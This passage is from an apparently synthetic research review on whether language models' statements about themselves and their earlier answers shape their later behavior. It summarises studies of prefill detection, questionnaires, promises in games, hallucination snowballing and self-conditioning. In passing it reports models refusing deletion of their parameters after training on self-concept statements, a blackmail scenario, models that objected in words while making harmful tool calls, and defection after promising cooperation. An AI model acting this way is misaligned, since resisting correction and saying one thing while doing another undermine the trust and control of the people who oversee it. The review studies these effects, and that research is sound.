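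(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β,

where S is the token's surprise, H is the entropy before it, H′ is the entropy after it, and a and β are fitted constants. A token that is more surprising than expected leaves the model less certain about what comes next. They also found a pattern of activations that tracks surprise, and when they pushed the activations toward higher surprise, the entropy rose. This gives a model some sensitivity to text it didn't write. In a comparison of five post-trained models, each one was most confident when reading its own replies. The base version of Llama showed almost no such difference, so post-training seems to produce it.

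When a model explicitly reports an insertion, it uses a different mechanism. G. and Lindsey gave Llama prompts such as "Think of a food", started its reply with "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone had supplied the beginning. Llama could often tell. The probability that it reported an insertion was between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the keys and values stored for the user's message with those from a prompt that asked for haggis. The reply stayed the same, but the probability fell below 0.01 on four of the five topics tested and to 0.16 on the fifth. On all eight topics, they could also make the model report an insertion in a reply it had written freely. So the report depends on whether the reply fits what the question would have led the model to say, and the model can miss a real insertion or report one that never happened.

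### Which models still accept prefill

Software outside the model can keep a record of the original conversation, which the model itself lacks. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, each block of reasoning from Fable 5.1 carries a signature that ties it to the conversation before it. If a developer edits an earlier turn and sends the block back, Anthropic's server rejects the request. By default, this applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. An experimenter can remove the reasoning and try again, but then the transcript differs from the original in both the edited turn and the missing reasoning.

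Wang and colleagues tried half-finished sentences such as "I prefer coffee because I" on 75 combinations of model and provider, covering 14 developers, and only 23 reliably continued them. Claude models after the 4.5 generation, including Fable 5.1, reject prewritten text at the start of a reply, so the Claude models in the study are well behind the current ones. Experimenters can repeat all three conditions on open models, but only the past-turn condition on newer Claude models.

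Software between the experimenter and the model can change the experiment. Agno, a company that makes tools for building AI agents, describes one case in a release note, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). When a conversation ends with an assistant message and the model doesn't support prefill, Agno's software now adds a user message at the end. An experimenter who meant to write the start of the model's reply would instead be testing a past turn without knowing it.

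### Reading a prefill result

A null result could mean that the trained disposition is strong, or that the inserted text is so unlike the model's own that it has little effect. The evidence for the second explanation is mixed. In the preference experiments, foreign wording hardly changed the model's resistance. In the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues studied, sentences the model had generated had a large effect, but sentences from outside had almost none. The studies differ in many ways, including that the preference experiments inserted whole arguments about trivial choices, while the blackmail study inserted single sentences into a high-stakes plan. Style may matter in a new setting, so it is worth using a statement sampled from the model in another run whenever it can supply one.

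Excluding trials in which the model answers "not me" would select for certain questions and styles, because the answer depends on the inserted text and on how the experimenter asks. For example, Opus's balanced accuracy on altered reasoning rose from 72% to 96% when it could reason before answering. Excluding these trials also wouldn't remove the model's resistance to the inserted text, since most of it occurs when the model doesn't detect the insertion.

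A model that gambles more after a false statement that it is reckless may not be responding to what the statement means. G. and Lindsey found that a prefill on an unexpected topic makes the rest of Llama's reply less predictable. If something similar happens with choices, a false self-description could raise a gambling rate from 20% toward 50% just by making the model more erratic. Testing the opposite statement wouldn't reveal this, because "I'm very careful" is not unexpected from a cautious model. A better check is to include gambles that the model normally takes 80% of the time. That rate should rise if the model is responding to the word "reckless" and fall if it has only become more erratic.

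### When the measure is something else

Wang and colleagues do not test the fourth step. They insert a preference for blockbuster games and then check whether the model prefers blockbuster games, so they measure more self-description. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 insert a self-description and measure a different behavior, and those that come closest put the self-description in the prompt instead of the model's turn.

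Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, studied beliefs such as being incapable or worthless. Their main experiments trained the belief into the weights, but they also gave it to models in the prompt, as a one-sentence statement or a longer description of a person, sometimes with examples. They compared each negative belief with its positive counterpart, which serves as the opposite-statement control. Their behavioral measures included whether a model answers "I don't know" to factual questions and whether it states a need of its own. With the most effective prompt for each case, the belief changed behavior in the predicted direction in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both exceptions were competence-related tasks in one small model, Qwen3-8B. The result gives some support to the view that self-descriptions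 matter, though using the most effective prompt favors a positive finding.

In *The Quine Test*, reading another model's ordinary self-description changed a model's choices, as the 12-point figure shows, but mostly didn't bring them closer to the choices of the model that wrote it. Babu and colleagues then wrote three short policies, one of which told a model to favor caution and human oversight, and had models describe themselves while following a policy. They gave these descriptions to other models that had never seen the policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical choices, the readers' similarity to the policy-following model rose by 0.185 from about 0.68. Ordinary self-descriptions produced no gain on the same questions. A false self-description can therefore change choices it doesn't mention, provided it commits to something definite. Most of what assistants write about themselves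 by default apparently makes no such commitment.

Training can produce larger effects. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on statements such as "I am my parameters" refused to let those parameters be deleted 45 percentage points more often, but in that case the self-description is in the weights, not the context.

Neither prompt experiment shows whether a self-description would have the same effect in the model's own turn. Post-training teaches models to be what the prompt tells them to be, so a model that reads "I am incapable" in the prompt may be following an instruction. If the same sentence appeared in the model's own turn, it would have to affect behavior in some other way.

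## Do models act on what they have said about themselves?

When a model answers a questionnaire about itself, it writes a self-description in its own turn, so researchers don't have to insert one. They can then give the model a task and check whether its behavior matches its answers. In the studies a skeptic would cite first, the behavior mostly didn't match.

### Steady answers, unrelated behavior

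Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave language models two questionnaires that psychologists use on people. One covers the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other covers self-control. Post-training made the models' answers steadier. Big Five scores varied 40% less in post-trained models than in base models, and self-control scores varied 45% less.

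The researchers then gave 12 post-trained models four tasks:

- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards bring points and bad cards cost points, so turning over more cards is riskier.
- In a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to give way to the user's opinion, the model answers moral dilemmas and then answers them again after the user has taken the opposite view.
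- In a test of honesty, the model answers factual questions, states its confidence, and rates its confidence again when it sees its answer.
- In a test of implicit bias, the model matches good and bad attributes to two social groups.

Each model completed the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, across different system prompts and temperatures, with repeats. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, was the only one that clearly beat chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

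These figures count against using personality scores to predict behavior, but they don't quite show that the two are unrelated. If there were no links, about 5% of the tests should have come out significant. Also, a link that ran opposite to the human one would be counted as a failure in the study, for example if a model turned over more cards when it had called itself anxious.

Han and colleagues also put descriptions of an agreeable character into the prompt, then tried to predict from a model's scores whether the prompt had included one. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds of a description by about 50. The same increase in sycophancy, which tends to accompany agreeableness in people, multiplied them by 1.03. So the descriptions changed what the models said about themselves but barely changed how sycophantic they were.

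### A description of AI assistants in general

Broad traits predict behavior only weakly even in people, so a fairer test would ask a model about the exact behavior in question. Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models this way, running three of them both with and without reasoning. Their nine evaluations covered behaviors such as lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools, and each evaluation had many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition was an exam subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. They asked the model to predict its rate in each condition, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behavior, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated to it.

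When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behavior. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. When the researchers showed them the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation with each model's own behavior was similar, at 0.28. The average of the *other* models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation with a model's behavior, at 0.35.

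The models did have individual habits that they could have reported. The share of reliably measurable variation in behavior that was specific to the model was only about 4% on a test of factual capability, but it reached about 97% on some evaluations with tools. Asking models about themselves mainly changed how high a rate they gave. Where a high rate would be harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

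This is strong evidence against treating a model's self-description as a reliable report of its behavior. It has little bearing on whether self-descriptions affect later behavior, though, because the predictions were not in the context when Blandfort and Pawar measured the behavior.

### The same questions, together and apart

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that *The Personality Illusion* had also kept its questionnaires and tasks in separate conversations. To make the missing comparison, they had 11 models complete the questionnaire and the task in one conversation in some runs and in two separate conversations in others. The four tasks were much the same as before.

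Other, more specific questions are based on the *theory of planned behavior*, which predicts an action from a person's attitude to it and intention to carry it out. Each questionnaire has 13 statements about one policy, and the model rates its agreement with each from 1 to 7. For the moral dilemmas, one version includes "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently", and the other has "deferring to the user when uncertain" instead. For the card game, the two policies are a loss-averse strategy and a gain-seeking one. Neither the questionnaire nor the task includes an instruction to be consistent.

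The researchers combined three system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds into 27 settings. Each setting had two policies, giving 54 observations for each model and task. The researchers scored how well the model's behavior fitted the policy named in the questionnaire, and correlated this score with the model's answers.

| Task | Answers used | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Difference (95% interval) |
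|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Intention | +0.47 | −0.07 | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
| Honesty | Attitude | +0.67 | +0.53 | 0.14 (0.04 to 0.25) |
| Card game | Intention | +0.22 | +0.12 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.07 (not significant) |

The difference between the two columns is a rough estimate of the feedback effect. In separate conversations, the model's answers aren't in the context when it does the task, so any correlation must come from a common cause, such as the weights, the system prompt or the temperature. In a shared conversation, the same causes are present, but the text of the questionnaire and answers can also affect behavior, so any increase in the correlation should reflect the text's effect. The estimate is rough because correlations don't add up neatly and don't measure how far behavior moved.

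On this reading, what models said about sycophancy was linked to what they did only when the questionnaire was in context. For honesty, most of the link remained without it. In the card game, the link was weak with or without the questionnaire, and there was no clear difference between the two conditions.

The correlations for implicit bias are probably negative because the models sorted words in nearly the same stereotyped way whatever came before. Their bias scores in the two kinds of conversation had a correlation of 0.98. If a model agrees more strongly with unbiased sorting than with fast, intuitive sorting, but sorts the same way regardless, its behavior will always fit worse with the policy it endorsed more. This makes the correlation negative even if good intentions don't make bias worse. When the researchers compared matched pairs of runs using the raw bias scores, they found a weak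 positive link of 0.16.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With all tasks combined, only 2 of the 11 kept a significantly positive correlation across separate conversations. These were Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 0.75 in a shared conversation to 0.65 in separate ones, and Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Llama was apparently less consistent with its answers when it had them in view. Qwen3-235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −0.53 in a shared conversation and 0.10 in separate ones, so it tended to go against its answers only when it could see them.

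### Was it the answers or the questions?

The models' average behavior is more revealing than the correlations. Before the task, Kocielnik and colleagues also had the models fill in a Big Five questionnaire, which covers general traits and doesn't mention dilemmas or cards.

| In the conversation before the task | Dilemmas on which the model gave way | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |
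| Big Five questionnaire | 17% | 13.2 |
| Questionnaire on independent judgment (dilemmas) or loss-averse play (cards) | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questionnaire on deferring when uncertain (dilemmas) or gain-seeking play (cards) | 43% | 18.9 |

Models that otherwise gave way on more than half the dilemmas almost never did so after a questionnaire on independent judgment. Qwen3-235B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 reversed almost completely. The models' answers to the questionnaire were fairly similar whether or not a task followed in the same conversation, so the change was in their behavior on the dilemmas.

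The models may have used independent judgment because they had just been given 13 statements about it, rather than because they had described themselves as likely to use it. Those statements strongly suggested how to behave, and each model added only a list of 13 numbers. A user who wrote "Please think about the merits of independent judgment" might have got the same result without any self-description.

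Three details in the data suggest that the wording of the questions caused much of the change in behavior on the dilemmas. First, switching from one policy to the other shifted the models' behavior by an average of 7.5 standard deviations, but their stated attitude by only 0.92. Second, Kocielnik and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs and found that models whose stated intentions differed more between the two policies didn't differ more in how often they gave way (a correlation of −0.02). Third, the questionnaire about deferring to the user *reduced* deferring from 55% to 43%. Filling in any questionnaire, whatever its topic, seems to make the models less likely to give way.

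The card game provides the best evidence that the answers affect behavior. The same matched comparison gave a correlation of 0.46, and this was the only task in which answers and behavior rose together even among runs that named the same policy. But a common cause could still explain this, since some models may respond more strongly to wording in both their answers and their play. The overall difference between shared and separate conversations also isn't significant in this task.

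The two explanations can be written as a sum. Let D(q, a) be how often a model gives way after questionnaire q with recorded answers a. The subscript *i* stands for the independent-judgment version and *d* for the deferring version, each with the answers the model gave to it. Then

D(qᵢ, aᵢ) − D(q_d, a_d) = [D(qᵢ, aᵢ) − D(qᵢ, a_d)] + [D(qᵢ, a_d) − D(q_d, a_d)].

The left side is the observed gap, 0% minus 43%. In the first bracket, the questions stay the same and the recorded answers change, so it is the effect of the self-description. In the second, the recorded answers stay the same and the questions change, so it is the effect of the wording. The study measured only the left side, because it always paired the model's answers with the questions that had produced them.

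A clean test would keep the questions fixed and change only the answers. An experimenter could give a model the independent-judgment questionnaire, then write thirteen 7s into its turn in half of the transcripts and thirteen 1s in the other half. If the model gives way on 0% of dilemmas after the 7s, then a rate of 2% after the 1s would mean that the questions' wording caused nearly all of the effect, while a rate of 40% would mean that the answers did. Repeating the test with less extreme answers, taken from the model's other runs, would be a useful check. Sampling the same questionnaire many times at one setting and comparing runs with different answers would give the same information more slowly. Kocielnik and colleagues used only three seeds per setting, too few for this comparison.

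The Big Five questionnaire also needs a control. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that any self-report in the context disturbs later behavior, even if it doesn't mention that behavior. The results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a simpler one, that filling out any long form disturbs later behavior. A questionnaire of the same length about the weather would help distinguish the two explanations, as passages about ocean currents did in *The Quine Test*.

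Within each model, the Big Five traits had almost no correlation with behavior on the dilemmas or the cards (0.07 at most, with intervals that include zero). Yet filling in the questionnaire cut the rate of giving way by more than two-thirds. The effect can be large while the correlation is zero if every version of the answers pushes behavior the same way. A lack of correlation between self-descriptions and behavior therefore doesn't show that self-descriptions have no effect.

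### Does a persona close the gap?

The links across conversations may be weak because a model with no assigned character has no settled identity to report. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by replacing the 27 settings with 30 short character descriptions in the system prompt, including one of a former Olympic discus thrower and one of a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians.

The characters made self-descriptions much more reproducible. With only the system prompts, temperatures and seeds to tell runs apart, a model's openness scores from two separate conversations had a correlation of 0.01, so the variation from run to run was essentially noise. With the characters, it was 0.61. (This also helps to explain the weak results for traits in general, since noise can't predict anything.)

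As in *The Personality Illusion*, a persona in the prompt made models describe themselves more distinctly but did not make their behavior match. None of the nine models that had lacked a significantly positive link across conversations gained one. The correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and the one for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. But the characters mostly consist of a job or a hobby, and it isn't obvious how a discus thrower should differ from a bus driver in reporting confidence on trivia questions. A stronger test would use characters whose descriptions include something relevant to the behavior being measured.

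### Writing about an inner state first

In questionnaires, most of the words come from the experimenter. Another approach is to have a model write about its own state in its own words and then give it another task.

In an early study, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write about 100 words on something that made them feel anxious, or on a neutral fact. They then placed these texts before questions for six models. All six scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones. Answering a questionnaire is still self-description, so the second test is more relevant here. The models read short scenes, such as one in which a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab, and had to say who was uncomfortable with the phone. The scene doesn't include this information,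 so naming either person counts as a biased answer.

Most of the increase in bias came from including any text at all, although the title suggests that anxiety caused it. Compared with no text, anxious texts multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 and neutral texts by about 2.0, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the two effects. Beyond this effect, texts that produced higher anxiety scores went with slightly more bias (a coefficient of 0.08, against 0.62 and 0.71 for the presence of the anxious and neutral texts). GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1 didn't show even this link. Both may have seen the bias test in training, as OpenAI confirmed for GPT-4.

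It is also unclear whose anxiety it was, because four of the six models were reading text that another model had written. All of these models are long out of date, but *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) extends the idea from single questions to series of decisions.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, had models write about their own processing. The prompt told a model to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. The researchers then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Six of the seven models described an experience in 66% to 100% of these trials, compared with at most 2% of trials after control prompts. The seventh, Claude Opus 4, described one in every trial after the self-referential prompt,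 but also in every trial with no preparatory prompt.

In a later experiment, the models did the self-referential writing and then responded to 50 paradoxes, such as planning the demolition of a city without harming anyone. Another model scored each reply for self-awareness from 1 to 5. Scores were higher after the self-referential writing than after any of the controls. Berg and colleagues describe this as transfer to a separate area of behavior. That seems too generous, because every paradox ended with a request for the model to reflect on whether it felt any internal conflict, so the replies being scored were again self-descriptions. Berg and colleagues don't report whether the models solved the paradoxes differently.

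In the controls, models that had first written about Roman history, or about consciousness as a concept, scored lower than models that had written nothing. An earlier passage affects later answers partly by setting a tone, and an essay on Rome seems to set an impersonal one. Because the self-referential prompt stays in the context with the model's writing, the comparison can't separate the effect of the writing from that of the instruction. One way to separate them would be to keep the prompt but swap in writing from another run.

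### Promises kept and broken

A promise should be the kind of statement most likely to affect a model's later behavior, since it names the behavior and people usually treat it as binding. Several studies from 2026 compare what models say they will do with what they then do. But the share of promises a model keeps doesn't measure the effect of promising, because the model might have acted the same way without the promise.

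*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes an experiment that measured models' stated commitment to a rule and then put them under pressure to break it. In every run, the model stated a strong or absolute commitment. Google's Gemma then broke the rule in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Zhipu's GLM in 6.2%. The commitments may have kept the models to the rule, or the models may have followed it just as often without them. The results can't show which, because no run produced a weak commitment for comparison.

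Models sometimes do what they said they would, but not always. In a repeated game in *From Apology to Action* (2026), a Gemini model said it would cooperate in the next round and did. A Claude model proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while the other player cooperated. The paper presents these as selected examples, so they don't show how often either outcome occurs.

A model's words and actions can conflict within a single exchange. *Lumen-bench* (2026) includes 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. An AI judge found that in 8.57% of them, the model refused or objected in words while making a harmful tool call. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the share was 137 out of 272, or about half. If the refusal came first, it was already in the context but didn't prevent the action a few tokens later. If the call came first, the refusal couldn't have influenced it, so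 a study of feedback would need to separate the two orders.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that a model can't keep because its deployment lacks the necessary ability. For example, a chatbot with no memory between conversations may promise to check in next week, but it will fail to do so however strongly its statements influence its behavior. Researchers who count broken promises should exclude these, because they aren't evidence of whether the model was willing to keep its promise.

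*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and the closest to an experiment on feedback, though it was designed for a different purpose. It placed nine models in six games from economics. Before each choice, the players made a public, non-binding announcement of what they would do. On average, the models did something else in 56.6% of scenarios, and in most of those cases they didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

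Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements rather than letting the models write them, going through every combination, so that all models would face the same temptations. They expect models that break assigned promises to break their own as well. That seems uncertain, since a model would presumably tend to announce what it was already inclined to do, and would keep its word more often for that reason alone.

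Assigned announcements make feedback easier to measure because they remove this common cause. They also provide a benchmark for the 56.6%. Three of the games have two options and three have six. If every announcement came up equally often, a model that ignored its own announcement would contradict it half the time in the two-option games and five times out of six in the others, or about 67% of the time if each game counts equally. The observed rate is lower, which hints that the announcements had some influence even though the models broke most of them. The direct test is to compare scenarios that are identical except for the model's own announcement and measure, for example, how much more often it volunteers after announcing that it will.

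## Do models stick to answers they have already given?

An announcement in a game isn't right or wrong when a model makes it, so if the model keeps to it, it is hard to tell whether the announcement had any influence. Answers to questions of fact and arithmetic are easier to study. If a model defends an answer that it would reject in a new conversation, something in the current conversation has changed its output, and an experimenter can hide or replace the earlier answer to see whether that answer was the cause. Earlier answers often have large effects. Whether statements such as "I'm cautious" have similar effects depends on why models stick to their answers.

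### A wrong "no" and its justification

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't a prime number and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 doesn't divide 9677. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls this *hallucination snowballing*, in which a model commits to a mistake and then supports it with further mistakes that it wouldn't otherwise make.

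They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number prime? All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator both represent a given state and attend a given college? The right answer was always no.
- Given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, can a traveler get from one city to another? The right answer was again always no.

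Supporting a wrong answer to any of these questions takes a specific false claim, such as an incorrect factor, a senator's name or a flight that isn't on the list. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning. ChatGPT got 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 16.6%, and both justified every wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 87%.

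Their explanation starts with the limited computation a transformer can do before it produces a token. Testing a large number for factors takes many steps, so an immediate "No" is often little better than a guess. Once "No" is in the context, the most likely continuation is a reason for that answer, since explanations in the training text usually agree with the answers they follow. This resembles the delusions that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own output as evidence about the world.

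The percentages are less certain than they look. Every claim the models had to check was false, so a model that tended to reject claims would have scored well. Including some true claims would have revealed such a tendency. Zhang and colleagues also didn't replace the opening word "No" and compare what followed, so their results show that the false claims depend on the conversation, but not how much of that effect comes from that word.

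### What changed when models began to reason first

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before they answered. They then made no errors on the senator questions, and got at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions wrong. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved snowballing, because a mistake in the reasoning became a premise for later steps. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and went on to consider the third.

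Most current assistants reason before answering, so they rarely commit to an opening "No" before working through the question. The original questions are now mainly of historical interest, but mistakes can still snowball within the reasoning. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes reasoning steps that a model gets wrong in context but right when asked about the same point separately. According to *FoE* (2026), correcting the original mistake greatly reduces new errors, but correcting a later one usually doesn't stop them if the original remains in the text.

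More reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. In a transcript from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b goes from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and the answer is wrong. This single example doesn't show that better reasoning makes models less reliable overall. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of a trade-off between reasoning and reliability and found no matched comparison that establishes one.

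Models rarely overturn an answer once it appears in their reasoning. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another model mark every point where a solution reached an answer. More than 90% of the passages between one answer and the next confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

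This may not show strong attachment to the first answer, because many of those answers were correct. A model with no attachment would usually reach the same correct answer if it solved the problem twice. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) has a similar difficulty. It reports that a wrong first step tends to lead to a wrong final answer, but a hard problem could cause both. To measure attachment, an experimenter has to hide the first answer and let the model try again.

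### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, made this comparison with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They asked it 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees, and it replied "a" or "b" without reasoning. In a second request, they repeated the exchange, with the first answer either left in the model's turn or replaced with "xx", and asked for a final answer.

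The second request also contained advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. No advising model existed, so the researchers could choose the advice and the stated accuracy.

Overall, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see the answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the advice opposed its answer, it changed 39.2% of the time with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. With no advice, it never changed its answer when it could see it. The averages imply that it changed about 12% of the time when it couldn't, which is roughly how often it would contradict itself by chance.

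| Model | Increase in changes of mind when the first answer was hidden | Opposing advice, answer shown | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Rise in confidence from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 39.2% | 85.0% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 39.2% | 73.8% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 83.8% | 87.9% | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 36.2% | 81.8% | not measured |

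GPT-4o followed opposing advice almost as often when it could see its earlier answer as when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer made a difference mainly when there was no advice. In that case, GPT-4o changed 0.7% of visible answers and 35.2% of hidden ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had the largest overall difference between the visible and hidden conditions, though Kumaran and colleagues tested it on only 150 questions per condition. At least in that model, reasoning before the final answer didn't remove the attachment to the earlier one.

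The researchers measured confidence by taking the probabilities that the model gave to "a" and "b" and rescaling them to match how often it was right. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That increase isn't justified, because the first answer contains no new information about the city. Suppose the model gives "a" a probability of 0.7 and "b" a probability of 0.3, these probabilities are accurate, and the sampler happens to draw "b". The draw depends on those probabilities and on luck, neither of which says anything further about where the city is. So

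P(b is right | question, first answer b) = P(b is right | question) = 0.3.

An ideal reasoner with the same knowledge as the model would ignore the first answer, unless the model had reached it through long reasoning that was no longer visible. The answer would then summarize work that the model couldn't quickly repeat.

Gemma also gave too much weight to advice. On a two-way question, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin flip. Yet when Gemma's first answer was hidden, it switched to the option such an adviser recommended more than half the time, unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

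### Three checks on the cause

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was sticking to its answers simply by copying the letter from its earlier turn without rereading the question. They gave it an easier task, choosing which of two two-digit numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer, so it must have been using the question as well as the earlier answer.

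This rules out blind copying on an easy task, but not copying when a model is unsure, as it is on the latitude questions. The figures also average over different kinds of advice, so they don't show how often a model would have kept the planted answer if it had seen that answer alone. Planting wrong answers to the latitude questions would have been a better test.

Another possible explanation is that text in the context might affect the model more than knowledge stored in its weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes, so that the facts needed to check the earlier answer were also in the context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible, in 17.2% of trials compared with 33.2% when it was hidden. The paper's main text reports no significant difference between the size of this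 effect and the original one, but a figure caption describes a significant reduction.

Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. They conclude that Gemma favors an answer only when the answer is its own. However, the new instructions also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown. Gemma may have ignored the answer for that reason, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a preference for its own answers.

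### When past errors cause new ones

A model can stick to a wrong answer, and its earlier errors can also make it worse at new questions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this second effect *self-conditioning* in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

The task requires only looking up numbers and adding them. The prompt lists common five-letter words with a number for each, such as 88 for "alarm" and −31 for "coach". Each turn gives the model a word, and it replies with the running total. If the first two words are "alarm" and "coach", the correct totals are 88 and then 57. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the total it last reported, so one mistake doesn't automatically make every later turn wrong.

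Long tasks are hard even at a constant error rate. A model that gets each turn right with probability p completes t turns without error with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, this falls to one half after 69 turns, even though accuracy on each turn stays at 99%. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it made the task harder.

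To separate these explanations, they wrote the model's past replies themselves, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, larger models did better, and three with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so length alone did them little harm. But even their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were an exception, as their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards these models for correct results, may have made them less likely to continue the pattern in the context. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make each answer depend less on earlier ones.

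Gemma 3 models still got worse after errors when prompted to think step by step, though this test was harder because the planted history contained faulty reasoning as well as wrong totals. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results. Removing older turns from the context helped, which is consistent with the errors in those turns causing the decline.

By contrast, o1-preview reasoned and still favored its visible first answer. One possible explanation is that o1-preview was answering the same question a second time, so its earlier answer was directly relevant, while each turn of the addition task requires a new sum. The models and tasks also differ in other ways. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) also finds that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. Reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models on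 problems that benefit from step-by-step work, but less often on LogiQA2, which the paper treats as a test of pattern recognition.

### Planted errors and ordinary ones

A history in which every total is wrong is much worse than most models would produce. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more ordinary case. Nine models played a controller in a long dialogue and saw either their own earlier replies or the correct ones. With the correct history, all nine models' replies were slightly closer to the reference text on BLEU-1, a score based on matching single words. There was no significant difference on average on ROUGE-L, which is based on longer matching sequences. But under one overloaded prompt, models that saw their own replies drifted steadily further from the reference text. In one dialogue, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required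 handoff, but it produced the handoff correctly when given the correct history. A model's own small errors may therefore do only slight damage until they become frequent or repetitive.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective, and an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may simply not know how to solve the problem.

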